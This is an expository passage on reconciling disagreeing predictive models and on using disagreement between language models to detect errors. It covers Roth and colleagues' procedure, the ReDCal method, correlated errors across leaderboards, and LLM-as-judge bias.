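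The data also have to be new to both models and come from the population of interest. Each update is certain to improve accuracy only when the group's real average is known. With a sample, a small correction may just fit noise, so the statement in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) that each update can only improve accuracy is not strictly true. The number of records that is enough to guarantee success does not depend on how complex the models are. It grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), apart from logarithmic terms, so cutting the share of disagreements (α) from 10% to 1% multiplies it by about 1,000.

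Two models can also agree and both be wrong. Roth and colleagues imagine one world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another in which a random half of the days are certain to be wet and the rest certain to be dry. Rainfall records alone cannot distinguish the two. Two forecasters who say 50% every day agree in either world, but in the second they are wrong about the chance of rain every day.

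The guarantee is also weak for small groups. In a group that makes up a share m of the population, the two average forecasts can still differ by as much as α/m + ε. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.15 for a tenth of the population and 0.55 for a fiftieth. For people on whom the models still disagree, Roth and colleagues suggest referring the case to human experts or using the forecast that favours the person, but both options are practical only if there are few such people.

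### Forecasts that agree and decisions that do not

Forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 are almost the same, but a doctor who treats every patient with a risk above one half would treat only one of the two patients. Two models can therefore nearly agree on every input and still lead to different decisions on many of them. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, show that Roth and colleagues' procedure can even make decisions worse. Their proof uses two equally common types of patient, here with specific numbers filled in:

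| Patient type | Truth | A before | B | A after reconciling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | ill | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B's forecast is higher for both types, so the two types form a single group. Half of this group is ill but A's average forecast is 0.3, so the procedure adds 0.2 to each of A's forecasts. The models now agree exactly, and A's Brier score has improved from 0.40 to 0.36. But with A's original forecasts, the doctor treated no one, which was right for the healthy half. With the new ones, the doctor treats the healthy patients and not the ill ones, so every decision is wrong.

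Du and colleagues' remedy, ReDCal, groups inputs by whether the two models' forecasts lead to different decisions. In the example, this singles out type 1, where A's forecast of 0.4 means no treatment and B's 0.6 means treatment. Type 1 patients are all healthy, so B's forecast is further from the truth, and ReDCal lowers it to 0. Both models then leave everyone untreated, which halves B's wrong decisions and adds none to A's. A second step checks, within the corrected group, that the average forecast is right among the inputs assigned to each decision. This limits how much an update can increase the losses from wrong decisions.

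In tests on two pairs of image classifiers, one for everyday objects and one for skin lesions, ReDCal reduced the losses from decisions more than the original procedure did but improved the Brier score less. The losses assigned to wrong decisions were random for the everyday objects and partly random for the skin lesions, so the size of the benefit in a real clinic remains uncertain. The choice of difference function matters here too, because grouping by the signed difference in scores improves the forecasts more, while grouping by whether the decisions differ does more to reduce the losses from decisions.

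### Errors that both models share

All of these corrections rely on outcomes or true labels. Without that information, when two models predict different labels, we know that at least one is wrong but not which one. Knowing their overall accuracies helps only a little. In the example with 60 inputs against 40, someone who always sided with the more accurate model would be wrong on 40 of the 100.

Comparing two models' outputs cannot reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models with two possible labels are each 80% accurate and disagree on 10% of inputs. The relation between error rates and disagreement implies that both are wrong on 15% of inputs, so the comparison misses three quarters of each model's errors. The analyst can estimate this share without labelling everything by labelling a random sample of the inputs on which the models agree. In this example, the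 models would be wrong on about one in six of those inputs.

With more than two possible answers, two models that are both wrong can still disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often they don't, using answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
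|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than they would have by guessing. Models from the same company matched more often, as did models with the same architecture, where that was known. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities.

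The comparison with random guessing probably overstates how alike the models are. Even models with nothing in common would often choose the same wrong option if it were tempting. A mistake in the answer key would also make models look more alike, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with accurate models. The cause matters less to someone using disagreement to detect errors, though, because disagreement can't reveal an error when both models give the same wrong answer.

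Shared errors also limit how much adding more models can help. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions that all 37 of its language models got wrong. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%. Disagreement would therefore signal a possible error on many of these questions, but not on those where all the models gave the same answer.

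*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on Colombian law and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right on more than 99%.

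The same problem affects language models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and scored other models against it. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because errors they shared with the judge counted as correct. Stronger models scored below their true accuracy, since their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the judge had erred. The method also often favoured models from the judge's own company.

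### Disagreement as a warning without labels

Disagreement can still be a useful warning if the two models' errors are different enough. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a second language model can be used to detect when the first is wrong. In their main method, the score is the perplexity of the first model's answer under the second model, so a more improbable answer scores higher. The second model doesn't have to generate an answer, which keeps computation low.

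The area under the ROC curve is here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. On MMLU, disagreement averaged 0.73 on this measure over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The first model's uncertainty can't be used to detect errors that the model makes confidently.

Gorbett and Jana also tried the simplest signal, which is whether the second model gives a different answer when asked the same question. For pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points, the averages were:

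| Benchmark | Improbability of the answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| TriviaQA with supporting text | 0.679 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA without supporting text | 0.761 | 0.789 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.623 | 0.898 |

Plain disagreement did at least as well on every benchmark, so the main advantage of the cheaper score is its cost. The results also show how much shared errors matter. For a yes-or-no signal, the area equals

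1 − (s + r)/2,

where s is the share of the first model's wrong answers that the second repeats, and r is the share of its right answers that the second contradicts. If the second model is a copy of the first, s = 1 and r = 0, and the area is 0.5, no better than guessing. The averages in the table imply that s + r was about 0.20 on GSM8K and 0.49 on MMLU. Part of the difference probably comes from the form of the answers. Two models that make different mistakes in a calculation rarely arrive at the same number, but MMLU offers only three wrong options.

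In all of these pairs, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so a disagreement was more likely to be the first model's error. On GSM8K, one of the checking models was 90% accurate and some of the models it checked were below 40%, so using it was close to using an answer key. On MMLU, however, the size of the accuracy gap made no clear difference, and one of the best results, 0.896, came from two models from different developers, each with about 7 billion parameters.

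Disagreement failed to identify errors for Mistral and Qwen models of similar accuracy on TriviaQA. The improbability score had an area under the ROC curve of 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the two models lacking the same knowledge. Their largest models had only 8 billion parameters. Disagreement may be a weaker warning among the strongest models, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors.
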